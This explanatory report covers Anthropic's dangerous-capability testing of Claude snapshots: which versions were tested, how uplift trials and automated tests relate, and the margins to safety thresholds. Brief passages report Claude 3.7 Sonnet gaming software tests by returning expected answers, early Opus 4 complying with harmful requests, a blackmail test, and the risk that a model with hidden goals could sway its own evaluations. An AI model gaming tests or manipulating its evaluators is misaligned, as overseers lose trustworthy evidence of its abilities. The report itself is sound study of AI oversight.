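# Dangerous-capability testing of Claude on pre-release snapshots

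## What is a model snapshot, and what does a safety verdict on Claude rest on?

Claude is a family of large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code, made by the American company Anthropic. Before releasing a new Claude model, Anthropic tests whether it could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon or mounting a cyberattack, and whether it could automate AI research. The company publishes the results and its release decision in a document called a system card. Some of this testing happens while the model is still in training, so it uses snapshots. A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anthropic's recent system cards report results for the final model unless they specify otherwise. The exceptions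 have included trials with human participants, so some of the evidence behind a release decision can come from a version that customers never received.

### From pretraining to release

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, is a good example to follow from start to finish because Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* lists the versions the company tested. The model was first pretrained to predict words across a very large body of text, including public web pages up to November 2024. Post-training then turned this text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic used people's judgments of the model's answers and Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written list of principles. It also used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This is how Claude 3.7 Sonnet acquired "extended thinking", a mode in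 which it works through a problem at length before answering.

Anthropic tested six snapshots during development. One was an early snapshot with minimal fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Two were helpful-only variants, which lack the harmlessness training that leads a model to refuse dangerous requests. Testers use these variants because they can't learn from a refusal what the model could do if it complied. Two more were release candidates, late snapshots under consideration for release, which Anthropic labeled V3.1 and V3.3. The sixth was the exact version released to customers. Anthropic generally ran every test on every snapshot but gave priority to the later ones, since they were more likely to resemble the model it would release. Testers also used the early rounds to adapt their methods to extended thinking, which was new, before the results counted.

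Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted snapshots in much the same way, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still distinguishes snapshots, a helpful-only version and the "final snapshots" behind its standard results. A helpful-only variant can differ from the released model in two ways, because it lacks part of the training and may also date from an earlier week.

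The relation between a model and a product has changed. Fable and Mythos share one set of weights. According to Anthropic's announcement of the current pair, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Much of the protection is therefore outside the weights, but any dangerous ability is in the weights themselves, which change from one snapshot to the next.

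### Why two snapshots of one model can differ in ability

Post-training continues after testing starts, and each further round changes the model's weights. More reinforcement learning on programming tasks can make a model better at programming, and perhaps at related tasks. It can also produce unwanted behavior. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed software tests by returning the expected answers directly instead of solving the general problem, because reinforcement learning had rewarded the shortcut. Anthropic noticed this in its training transcripts and partly corrected it before launch.

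Anthropic reports on its transparency page that early versions of Claude Opus 4 occasionally agreed to harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, when given certain instructions, and that several rounds of further training largely resolved this. That training changed what the model was willing to do, but only repeating the capability tests could show whether it also changed what the model was able to do.

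Ability doesn't always increase during training. Some snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, while others did better on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic saw the same pattern with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. If training only added ability, the latest snapshot should have scored highest on every test. Some of the variation may be noise, or may come from refusals by snapshots that had gone through safety training.

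A clearer case is Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had tested an early version of the model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that version "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". The training run behind it had ended in August or September, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The model evidently changed between the end of that run and its release.

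It is hard to say how much capability a few weeks can add. Anthropic gave a rough estimate of the general pace in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), an edition of the voluntary policy on catastrophic risk (RSP) that it first issued in September 2023. It estimated that a year of post-training improvements added about as much as a threefold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and that compute itself grew 4.2-fold a year. Spread evenly, a threefold yearly gain comes to only about 10% a month. But the estimate is informal and describes average progress in the field between 2018 and 2024. A single stretch of reinforcement learning may not spread its gains evenly over time or across skills, so a narrow skill such as planning laboratory work could jump while the average barely moved.

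### How Anthropic tests for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would make it easier to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic designs its evaluations to give warning before a model reaches the dangerous ability itself. It relies mainly on four kinds of evaluation, and the biological tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included all four.

Automated question sets are the easiest tests to repeat, because running an existing set on another snapshot takes little more than computing time. Anthropic used four tasks from LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark of laboratory skills such as reading figures and finding errors in protocols. Such sets become less useful as models improve, and Anthropic already considered LAB-Bench saturated, meaning that a score on it could no longer help to rule anything out. The company was also unsure how much this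 kind of knowledge matters compared with hands-on laboratory skill.

In an agentic task, the model works through many steps using software tools. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consultancy Deloitte helped Anthropic build one that approximates acquiring a dangerous virus in 13 subtasks. Anthropic decided in advance that a score below 50% would count toward ruling the danger out and a score above 80% toward ruling it in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, so this test alone did not rule the danger in or out.

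In expert red-teaming, specialists talk with the model to find out how much it could help an attacker. Deloitte's experts tested helpful-only and standard versions of Claude for three days and gave a judgment rather than a score. They found that the model was sometimes more capable than its predecessor but still made errors that would have caused a real attack to fail.

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Anthropic gave participants 12 hours, over two days, to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Of the four kinds, this comes closest to measuring the actual worry, which is what a person could do with the model, but it is also the hardest to repeat each time the weights change.

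All of these results depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to get a model's best performance. A model that fails a task may be incapable of it, or may only have lacked the right prompt. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's testers studied failures and rewrote their prompts to address them, and they sampled several answers to a question and used the best. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around safety training. It therefore had to test models without harmlessness training and, at a minimum, fine-tune them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. A test score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and how much more it can do is a matter of judgment.

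### Thresholds, safety levels and the rule-out

To reach a verdict, Anthropic judges a model's scores against capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed beforehand, that call for stronger protections once a model reaches them. The protections come in numbered sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each set has a security part, against theft of the weights, and a deployment part, against misuse by people with access to the model. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security should also stop criminal groups, terrorist organizations and less targeted state attacks. Since October 2024, "ASL" has referred only to the protections, so "an ASL-3 model" is loose shorthand for a model that Anthropic releases under ASL-3 protections.

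Version 2.2 of the RSP contained four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic must then have in place |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy such weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security protections |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially advance the weapons program of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 protections (expected, not yet specified) |
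| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that risks from a model with misaligned goals are acceptably low |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress, to about two years' worth in one | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

Cyberattacks had no threshold. Anthropic undertook to keep assessing them, before or after release, until it knew where a line should go.

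A rule-out is a finding that a model is far enough below a threshold that it does not need the next level of protection. To reach one, Anthropic had to make a positive case that the model was not dangerous. If it failed, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and strengthen its protections, even without proof of danger. The case had four parts. Anthropic had to map the likely threats and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to show that the result held when testers put as much effort into elicitation as a realistic attacker would. It also had to forecast, informally, how much scores would rise with more training and better elicitation before the next full round of tests.

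Sometimes an easier test is enough to show that a model falls short of a threshold. A model that cannot do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours can hardly replace a researcher, so Anthropic accepted failure at such tasks as enough to rule out both AI research thresholds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23% of the harder problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, which was below Anthropic's cutoff of 50%.

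When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined that the model had reached CBRN-3, but it could not rule that out. It therefore applied ASL-3 as a precaution, having ruled out the need for ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, showed more modest gains and stayed at ASL-2.

### Who decides

Under version 2 of the RSP, the Frontier Red Team, Anthropic's internal capability testers, ran the evaluations and wrote up the findings in a Capability Report. Another internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticized the report. Both documents went to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes sure Anthropic follows the policy, and these two people judged which safety level applied to the model. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the report with the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external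 body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first results were so complicated that the two teams went through several rounds of analysis and critique. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results, but made the decision itself.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the new version put less weight on binary thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic still judges some capabilities to be absent, however. In September 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon, but could not functionally replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons. It held this judgment "with some uncertainty".

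A finding that a model has a dangerous ability remains fairly reliable after further training. If the ability grows somewhat, protections are already in place, and if it shrinks, they are stronger than necessary. A rule-out, which claims that an ability is absent, is less secure because the model can gain ability after the test, even if the testers made no mistake. Anthropic allowed for some of this in version 2.2, which required a rule-out to hold barring "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", with headroom in case someone fine-tuned or stole the model in the months after testing. Anthropic also acknowledged there that such future effects are very difficult to estimate. So when Anthropic releases different weights from those it tested, the rule-out depends on how far below the threshold the snapshot was and how much the model could have changed since.

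## Which version did Anthropic test for each Claude release?

Since February 2025, Anthropic has tested most new Claude models at several points in training, and the version it released has usually been among those tested. But it has repeatedly run slower tests (uplift trials and, more recently, expert red-teaming) only on earlier snapshots. Anthropic discloses this in the system cards, but it has changed the wording several times, and in some cards readers have to compare passages many pages apart to find out which version produced a result.

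Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout its training and described this approach as new compared with its previous releases. The Claude 3 and 3.5 models of 2024 came before this practice. The table covers eight system cards, starting with the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Release | Versions tested | Version behind the published scores | Dangerous-capability evidence from another version |
|---|---|---|---|
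| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | One early snapshot, two helpful-only variants, two release candidates, the released model | Released model, unless specified | Uplift trials |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Several safety-trained and several helpful-only snapshots of each, and the final release candidates | Released model, unless specified | No general exception; any others noted test by test |
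| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Several safety-trained and several helpful-only snapshots, and the final release candidate | Generally the released model, but the highest-scoring snapshot for many dangerous-capability tests | Any test on which another snapshot scored highest |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | As for Opus 4.5 | As for Opus 4.5 | Red-teaming and uplift trials in biology, and any test on which another snapshot scored highest |
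| Mythos Preview (April 2026, limited release) | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version | Final snapshot unless stated, but the highest-scoring version for automated chemical and biological tests | Red-teaming and uplift trials, and any automated test on which another version scored highest |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Several snapshots, as a general practice | Final snapshot with safeguards, unless specified | No red-teaming or uplift trials in chemistry and biology; Anthropic relied on Mythos Preview's |
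| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Several snapshots, including an earlier helpful-only version | Final snapshots, unless specified | Red-teaming, uplift trials and automated tests on known biological weapons |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Several snapshots, including an earlier helpful-only version | Final snapshots, unless specified | Red-teaming, uplift trials and several scores on known biological weapons |

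### The six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic wanted to adapt its tests to extended thinking and to see how abilities related to catastrophic risk developed during training. These are reasons to test more versions, but not to skip the last one. A series of scores can also help predict whether more training would change the result. A score that has risen at every snapshot may well rise further with a little more training, while one that leveled off several snapshots ago is less likely to change.

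Anthropic ran each of the six snapshots in standard mode and with extended thinking where possible, so a single test could take up to twelve runs. The people who decided on the release received the highest scores any version had achieved. The system card gave the released model's scores unless Anthropic specified otherwise, so a published score could be lower than the one used in the release decision.

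Anthropic made an explicit exception for the uplift trials, which it did not repeat on the released model. Instead, it checked that the released model's performance on all automated tests "fell within the distribution" of the snapshot that the participants had used. This check is indirect, because it relies on inferring from automated test results that the two versions would have helped the participants about equally. The inference had some bearing on Anthropic's conclusion that ASL-2 protections were still appropriate, because the trials had found some uplift on tasks that stood in for weapons work. Anthropic did, however, see a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3.

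### How the wording changed during 2025

For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic listed the kinds of snapshot it tested rather than individual snapshots. It again repeated most tests on every snapshot, and it presented results from "the final, deployed model unless otherwise specified". Those results are only part of the evidence behind the release decision, for which Anthropic considered the release candidates together with the trends it had seen during training. Anthropic describes its decisions the same way in later cards, including the one for Mythos 5.1.

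Testing during development can also make its own results out of date. While Anthropic was fine-tuning the Claude 4 models, its specialists tested how they handled harmful requests and passed the findings to the fine-tuning team, which improved later versions. An early result therefore described a fault that the next version might not have. This is a good use of early testing, but a slow test of a dangerous capability may already be under way on the old weights when the model changes.

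Even quick tests did not always use the exact released weights. Anthropic ran only automated dangerous-capability tests on Claude Opus 4.1, an August 2025 update. A separate test of whether the model would resort to blackmail used in-training models that Anthropic called "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its safeguards tests on "final or near-final snapshots". Both descriptions concern model behavior, which further training can change quickly, and don't bear directly on a capability threshold.

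The most important change of the year came with Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Anthropic still "generally" presented results from the deployed model, but it added that "many of our dangerous capability evaluations measure whichever snapshot scored highest". With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had given decision-makers the highest scores and published the released model's scores. Now a dangerous-capability score published for Claude Opus 4.5 could come from a helpful-only snapshot that no customer had used. The highest score is a more cautious estimate of the worst case, but readers can't tell from it alone how much lower the released model scored.

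Anthropic had tried to test every snapshot of the earlier models in both thinking modes, but for Opus 4.5 it tested only the best-performing snapshots in both. It sampled each snapshot several times on agentic tasks, where results can vary widely by chance.

### Why the exception mattered for Opus 4.6

The introduction to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card states that every evaluation refers to the publicly available version unless otherwise specified. The biological tests are an exception, described about 160 pages later. Anthropic ran the automated tests on several snapshots, including the final one, and reported the highest score on each test. Because red-teaming and uplift trials took longer, Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot. After comparing performance on the automated tests, Anthropic was confident that this snapshot and the released model had comparable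 risk-relevant abilities.

By then, however, Opus 4.6 had largely saturated the automated tests for CBRN-4, the threshold for helping a state weapons program, and Anthropic wrote that they no longer gave a meaningful signal for a rule-out. It relied mainly on the uplift trials and red-teaming, which used a version that customers never received. The rule-out therefore also depended on the automated tests to show that this version was comparable to the released one. Anthropic acknowledged that the rule-out was less clear than it would have liked, but it attributed this to its limited knowledge of the threat and did not mention the choice of snapshot.

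Anthropic's staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, analyze results and fix problems. A model with hidden goals could in principle use this role to influence its own tests. Anthropic found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 and did not consider the risk significant, but expected it to grow as models became more capable and schedules stayed tight.

### Mythos Preview and evidence from internal use

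Anthropic dropped the list of snapshots from the introduction to the Claude Mythos Preview card. It instead explained briefly what snapshots are and stated that all results came from the final snapshot, with safeguards, unless otherwise stated. It gave the helpful-only analyses in the RSP section as an example of an exception. The biological section still specified which snapshots were used. As with Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot on automated tests and used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for the human tests.

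Anthropic also said that it chose the older snapshot using automated test results and "internal knowledge of the differences between snapshots". Readers of the card cannot check this knowledge, but it is relevant because the developers know what training they have added since and can judge whether it was likely to affect the model's biology capabilities.

Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity, so "the released model" here means the version those partners received.

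It is harder to tell which version Anthropic assessed for AI research ability, because it relied partly on the opinions of its own staff. None of the 18 employees it surveyed about Opus 4.5, or the 16 it surveyed about Opus 4.6, believed the model could fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job. Employees began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the system card appeared. Unlike a benchmark score, which comes from a particular snapshot, impressions formed over several weeks may cover more than one. An employee's view that a model can't do their job may therefore come partly from failures that later training fixed. Anthropic described employees' reports as inherently subjective and not necessarily reliable, but depended on them more because Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most objective tests.

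### Larger exceptions for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, for significant help with known weapons, and CB-2, for replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel ones. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for red-teaming, uplift trials and the automated CB-1 tests. It ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final version.

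The choice of version made little difference to the CB-1 verdict, since Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached that threshold and protects it accordingly. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but it called this judgment much less clear than for previous models and thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. The automated results behind the CB-2 judgment came from the final model, while the uplift trials and expert red-teaming used an older version.

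Anthropic's assurance that the two versions were alike had also become weaker. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had verified the match on every automated test. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it reported comparisons that gave it confidence. For Mythos 5, the most capable model it had trained up to then, it called the earlier snapshot "representative", but stated in a footnote that it had not directly compared the helpful-only version with the final model and only expected their risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar. That expectation is probably right in most respects, but it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

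The Mythos 5.1 card gives conflicting accounts of which snapshot Anthropic tested. Its summary of RSP findings begins by stating that all the evaluations "in this section" ran on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it says that red-teaming, uplift trials and automated CB-1 tests were prone to refusals, so several of the scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which participants in the human-run evaluations had also generally used. The first statement may be a drafting error, or "this section" may refer only to the summary, though the summary contains no tests of its own. The later passages are more specific and more reliable.

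Anthropic also gave a reason to think that the choice of version could have affected what the experts saw. The experts found that the model proposed over-optimistic plans, made scaling errors and presented guesses as reliable figures. Anthropic observed some of these faults in Mythos 5.1 itself, but noted that they might be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant that the red-teamers had used. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 partly because of the same kinds of weakness, including poor technical calibration and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Some of that weakness may therefore belong to the variant, though it is unclear how much. Anthropic also had other grounds for its conclusion, such as the model's weakness at producing novel ideas.

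For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the known difference is in outside testing. METR tested an early version that was, by contrast, stronger at AI research than the released model (see the previous section).

### Deliberate variants and older snapshots

Testing a helpful-only variant is not in itself a shortcoming, since it is sometimes the only version that can answer the question. In the card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reported a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version, which shows what an attacker might get after removing the refusals, was well below the necessary ability. The fully trained version, which ordinary customers would use, continued to refuse.

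The same kind of test gave a more concerning result for Mythos 5.1, whose helpful-only variant scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and measured success against simulated people. Anthropic had again chosen the variant to suit the question. Testing a variant from the last day of training would not have removed the doubt, because it concerns the test itself.

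Anthropic said it tested earlier snapshots of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview because human tests take time. For Mythos 5.1, it gave refusals as the reason. Refusals explain why the testers needed a helpful-only model, but not why that model came from an earlier point in training. Anthropic could in principle have made and tested a helpful-only version of the final snapshot, though this would have required more training and delayed the release.

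Anthropic ran one exercise on the final Mythos 5. It asked six PhD-level biologists, each working with an expert in using language models, to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. The task was defensive, so the model had no reason to refuse. The exercise took 16 hours and produced the strongest evidence of any single test that the model might be close to CB-2. This exercise shows that tests with human participants can use the final weights, at least when they are short and the task looks harmless. Weapons-related trials are harder to run this way because they need a model that won't refuse.

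A released model can also differ from a tested one when the weights are identical. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but adds classifiers, separate programs that detect requests on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. When a classifier detects such a request, Anthropic's apps pass it to an Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time of release. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal unless they set up a fallback. Anthropic therefore tests Mythos 5 to measure what the weights can do and Fable 5 to measure what the public gets, and it has committed to noting which one it used. On cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 often answers in its place.

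For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published results with and without its ASL-3 safeguards. The model responded harmlessly to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests without them and 98.76% with them, and when Anthropic reran the biology prompts, the safeguards blocked every harmful response. This comparison isolates the effect of the safeguards because nothing else changed. Comparing an earlier helpful-only snapshot with a final safety-trained one can't separate the effect of refusals from that of further training.

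### Releases that rely on another model's tests

For some releases, Anthropic ran no trials with human participants on any version. For example, it used only automated tests to assess Claude Opus 4.8 for chemical and biological risks. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.8 must be below the CB-2 threshold because it was no more capable in these areas than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already judged to be below that threshold.

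Most of the automated scores support the claim that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 and 0.89 on two long virology tasks, while Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94. On a set of virology questions with images, Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 and Mythos Preview scored 0.57. On nine general life sciences tests, Opus 4.8 did better on one, equally well on one and worse on seven.

Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two tests. It designed DNA fragments that got past screening for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview did so for none. Anthropic attributed the difference mainly to a grading script that had wrongly penalized a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was also slightly better at predicting the function of RNA sequences across a whole test set, but it was worse at predicting the top sequences and at designing new ones, which are closer to what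 a weapons developer would need. These explanations are plausible, but they show that calling Opus 4.8 "no more capable" than Mythos Preview is a judgment.

The other premise, that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, rested partly on red-teaming and uplift trials with an earlier snapshot of that model. Any uncertainty from using that snapshot therefore also applies to the conclusion about Opus 4.8, even though the automated tests of Opus 4.8 used its final version. Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview reduces this problem somewhat, because a small underestimate of Mythos Preview's capabilities matters less for a model well below it.

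Anthropic can't use this reasoning for a model that is more capable than all its predecessors. It said it had to assess Mythos 5's ability to automate research directly because no stronger model could serve as an upper bound. Most releases are not ahead of every earlier model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier, and it has since said that, as a general policy, it may skip uplift trials and other costly work for such models.

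Anthropic (2026) applied the same reasoning to two newer releases in its October 2026 model report. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was below the higher thresholds because Claude Opus 5.5, which did better on most tests, was below them. Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on Anthropic's general capability index, close to Opus 5.5's 169.12, but Anthropic estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was well behind in the skills needed for novel weapons.

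Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, because it was not at the frontier. Anthropic ruled out the CB-2 threshold by comparing Haiku with four stronger models that had not reached it. Haiku did better than two of them, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, which was one part of one test. Anthropic gave this result little weight because Haiku struggled to turn its predictions into new designs and did poorly on longer, open-ended research.

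## Why did the human bioweapons-planning trials use earlier snapshots, and how much does it matter?

Anthropic used earlier snapshots mainly because an uplift trial takes too long to repeat each time the weights change. How much this matters depends on how close the result was to the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 was so far below the threshold that the remaining training probably didn't change the conclusion. Claude Opus 4 was much closer, but Anthropic had already given it the stronger protections. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, came closest to the threshold.

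### Why the trials are hard to repeat

Each round of an uplift trial needs new participants, because someone who has already spent two days on a weapons plan knows too much to test the next version fairly. For the Claude 4 trial, Anthropic recruited participants through SepalAI and Mercor, which supply contract workers for AI projects. The trial had a control group and a group for each of the two models, with eight to ten people in each, so it required 24 to 30 people and up to 60 person-days of work. Deloitte then had to grade every plan.

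Later trials needed participants who were harder to find, because they tested whether a model could help experts. For one of the Opus 4.6 trials, Anthropic recruited 20 molecular biologists with PhDs and gave them up to 20 hours over three days. For Mythos 5, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. It also ran a chemistry trial with ten PhD chemists, three of whom could use only the internet.

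A trial on the final weights can't start until training ends, so the release would have to wait for recruitment, the trial itself and the grading. Anthropic cited this "longer time requirement" for Opus 4.5, and later for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

Few developers run such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of seven AI companies, lists a trial only for Anthropic. Anthropic does not run them for every release. It ran none for Opus 4.1 and, according to its *Claude 4 1 System Card*, the model had not advanced far enough beyond Opus 4 to require new evaluations.

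### The Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials

Anthropic ran two trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same planning task, one with outside participants from Sepal and one with its own staff. The outside participants averaged 24% without a model and 50% with a version of Claude. Staff averaged 27% without and 57% with. In both trials, the average score with the model was about 2.1 times the score without it. One staff member reached 91%, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

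Before the trials, Anthropic had decided that an average of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, while an average below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. From its analysis of the threat, it had also concluded that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, and that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. It had worked out these ratios for a "real-world" trial, in which people would also need materials, equipment, practical skill and persistence. A written plan requires none of these, so Anthropic considered it conservative to apply similar ratios to the written task.

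If people without a model average 25%, a perfect score is an uplift of only 4 times, so no model could have reached the upper limit of 5. In practice, the thresholds that mattered were the lower limit of 2.8 and the 80% mark.

Anthropic used "various model snapshots" in these trials, but not the released one. To reach the 2.8 limit, the released model would have had to raise the assisted scores by about a third, to 67% for the outside participants and 76% for staff. That would have been a large jump, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only about as helpful in the trial as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new).

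### What the check by automated scores can detect

Instead of repeating the trials, Anthropic compared the released model's automated test scores with the range the trial snapshot had produced over repeated runs. Scores vary from run to run, so if the released model's score falls inside that range, any change is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. This is good evidence against a big general gain in biology, which would probably have raised several scores at once.

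Passing this check is weaker evidence that the two versions were equally helpful. To show that, a tester has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then show that the real difference is smaller. Noisy tests make the check easier to pass, because a wider range lets a larger change go unnoticed, and some of these tests were noisy. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, which outside experts graded by hand, Anthropic first reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat human experts on 17 and later gave the figure as 18.

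Differences in safety training complicate the comparison. If the released model refused some test questions that the trial version answered, the refusals would lower its score and could cancel out a real gain in ability. But removing harmlessness training doesn't guarantee the highest score. On one of the long virology tasks for Claude 4, Anthropic found that the final, safety-trained models did better than the helpful-only variants it had tested.

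The automated tests also miss much of what a trial measures, which is how well a person does after many hours with the model. If a model became better at noticing a user's mistakes, or at leading someone back to a neglected step, participants would write better plans, but the model's score on multiple-choice questions might hardly change.

Comparing models gives some idea of how well automated scores predict trial results. In the Claude 4 round, Anthropic found that the models ranked in the same order on the long virology tasks as in the trial, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowest, Sonnet 4 slightly higher and Opus 4 well ahead. The 33 weapons questions did not show Opus 4's lead, because it and Sonnet 4 both beat experts on 17. On virology questions with images, Sonnet 4 did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it was more helpful in the trial. The check's reliability therefore depends on which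 tests it includes, and long tasks seem to predict trial results better.

Even long tasks can miss much of the difference between two models. In a later trial with PhD-level biologists, graders counted critical failures, errors that would each ruin the whole procedure. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Yet Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored only 0.02 and 0.03 higher on the two long virology tasks, so someone looking only at those tasks would have expected almost no change in the trial. Scores on the image questions rose more clearly, by 0.09, so a check across all the tests would have picked up some improvement.

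Another part of the same trial could be a closer substitute for repeating the human part. Anthropic also had a helpful-only Mythos Preview produce five protocols by itself, using software tools. They averaged 4.0 critical failures, about as many as the protocols people wrote with the model's help, and their scores fell between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the human group. Anthropic could run this exercise on an early snapshot and again on a late one. It would still need expert graders and a version that doesn't refuse, but it wouldn't have to recruit participants, and the model would do the same task the people had done.

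### How far Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were from the limit

In the Claude 4 trial, participants averaged 25% without a model, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic reported uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It said the Sonnet 4 group had used an earlier snapshot that was "likely less capable" than the released model. It gave no such warning about Opus 4, although those participants also used a version without safeguards.

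The acceptable limit is 2.8 times the control group's average score. With a control average of 25%, the limit is 70%. The table gives the same calculation for all four assisted groups.

| Assisted group | Control average | Assisted average | Score at 2.8 times | Distance to the limit | Relative gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% | 50% | 67% | 17 points | 34% |
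| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% | 57% | 76% | 19 points | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 70% | 28 points | 67% |
| Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 70% | 7 points | 11% |

The released Sonnet 4 would thus have had to score 28 points higher than the snapshot to reach the limit of 2.8. A smaller gain might have changed the verdict, though, because Anthropic considered Opus 4's 2.53 close enough to the limit that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. By the same standard, a Sonnet 4 score of 63%, 21 points above the snapshot's, would have led to the same conclusion, and a somewhat lower score might have too.

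A gain anywhere near that size seems unlikely. On the rubric used for Claude 4, Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.53 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.70 times for the Sonnet 4 snapshot. On a 25% baseline, that difference between two model generations is about four points. The full difference was probably somewhat larger, since the released Sonnet 4 was likely better than the snapshot. But for Sonnet 4 to match Opus 4, the training after the snapshot would have had to add about five times the measured difference.

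The trial was also only one of several pieces of evidence on Sonnet 4. Deloitte's red-teamers found that the model performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4. The long virology tasks were less reassuring, as Anthropic reported scores of 0.55 and 0.635, in the middle range where it considers further evaluation necessary. The uplift trial therefore had some influence on the verdict, though it wasn't decisive by itself.

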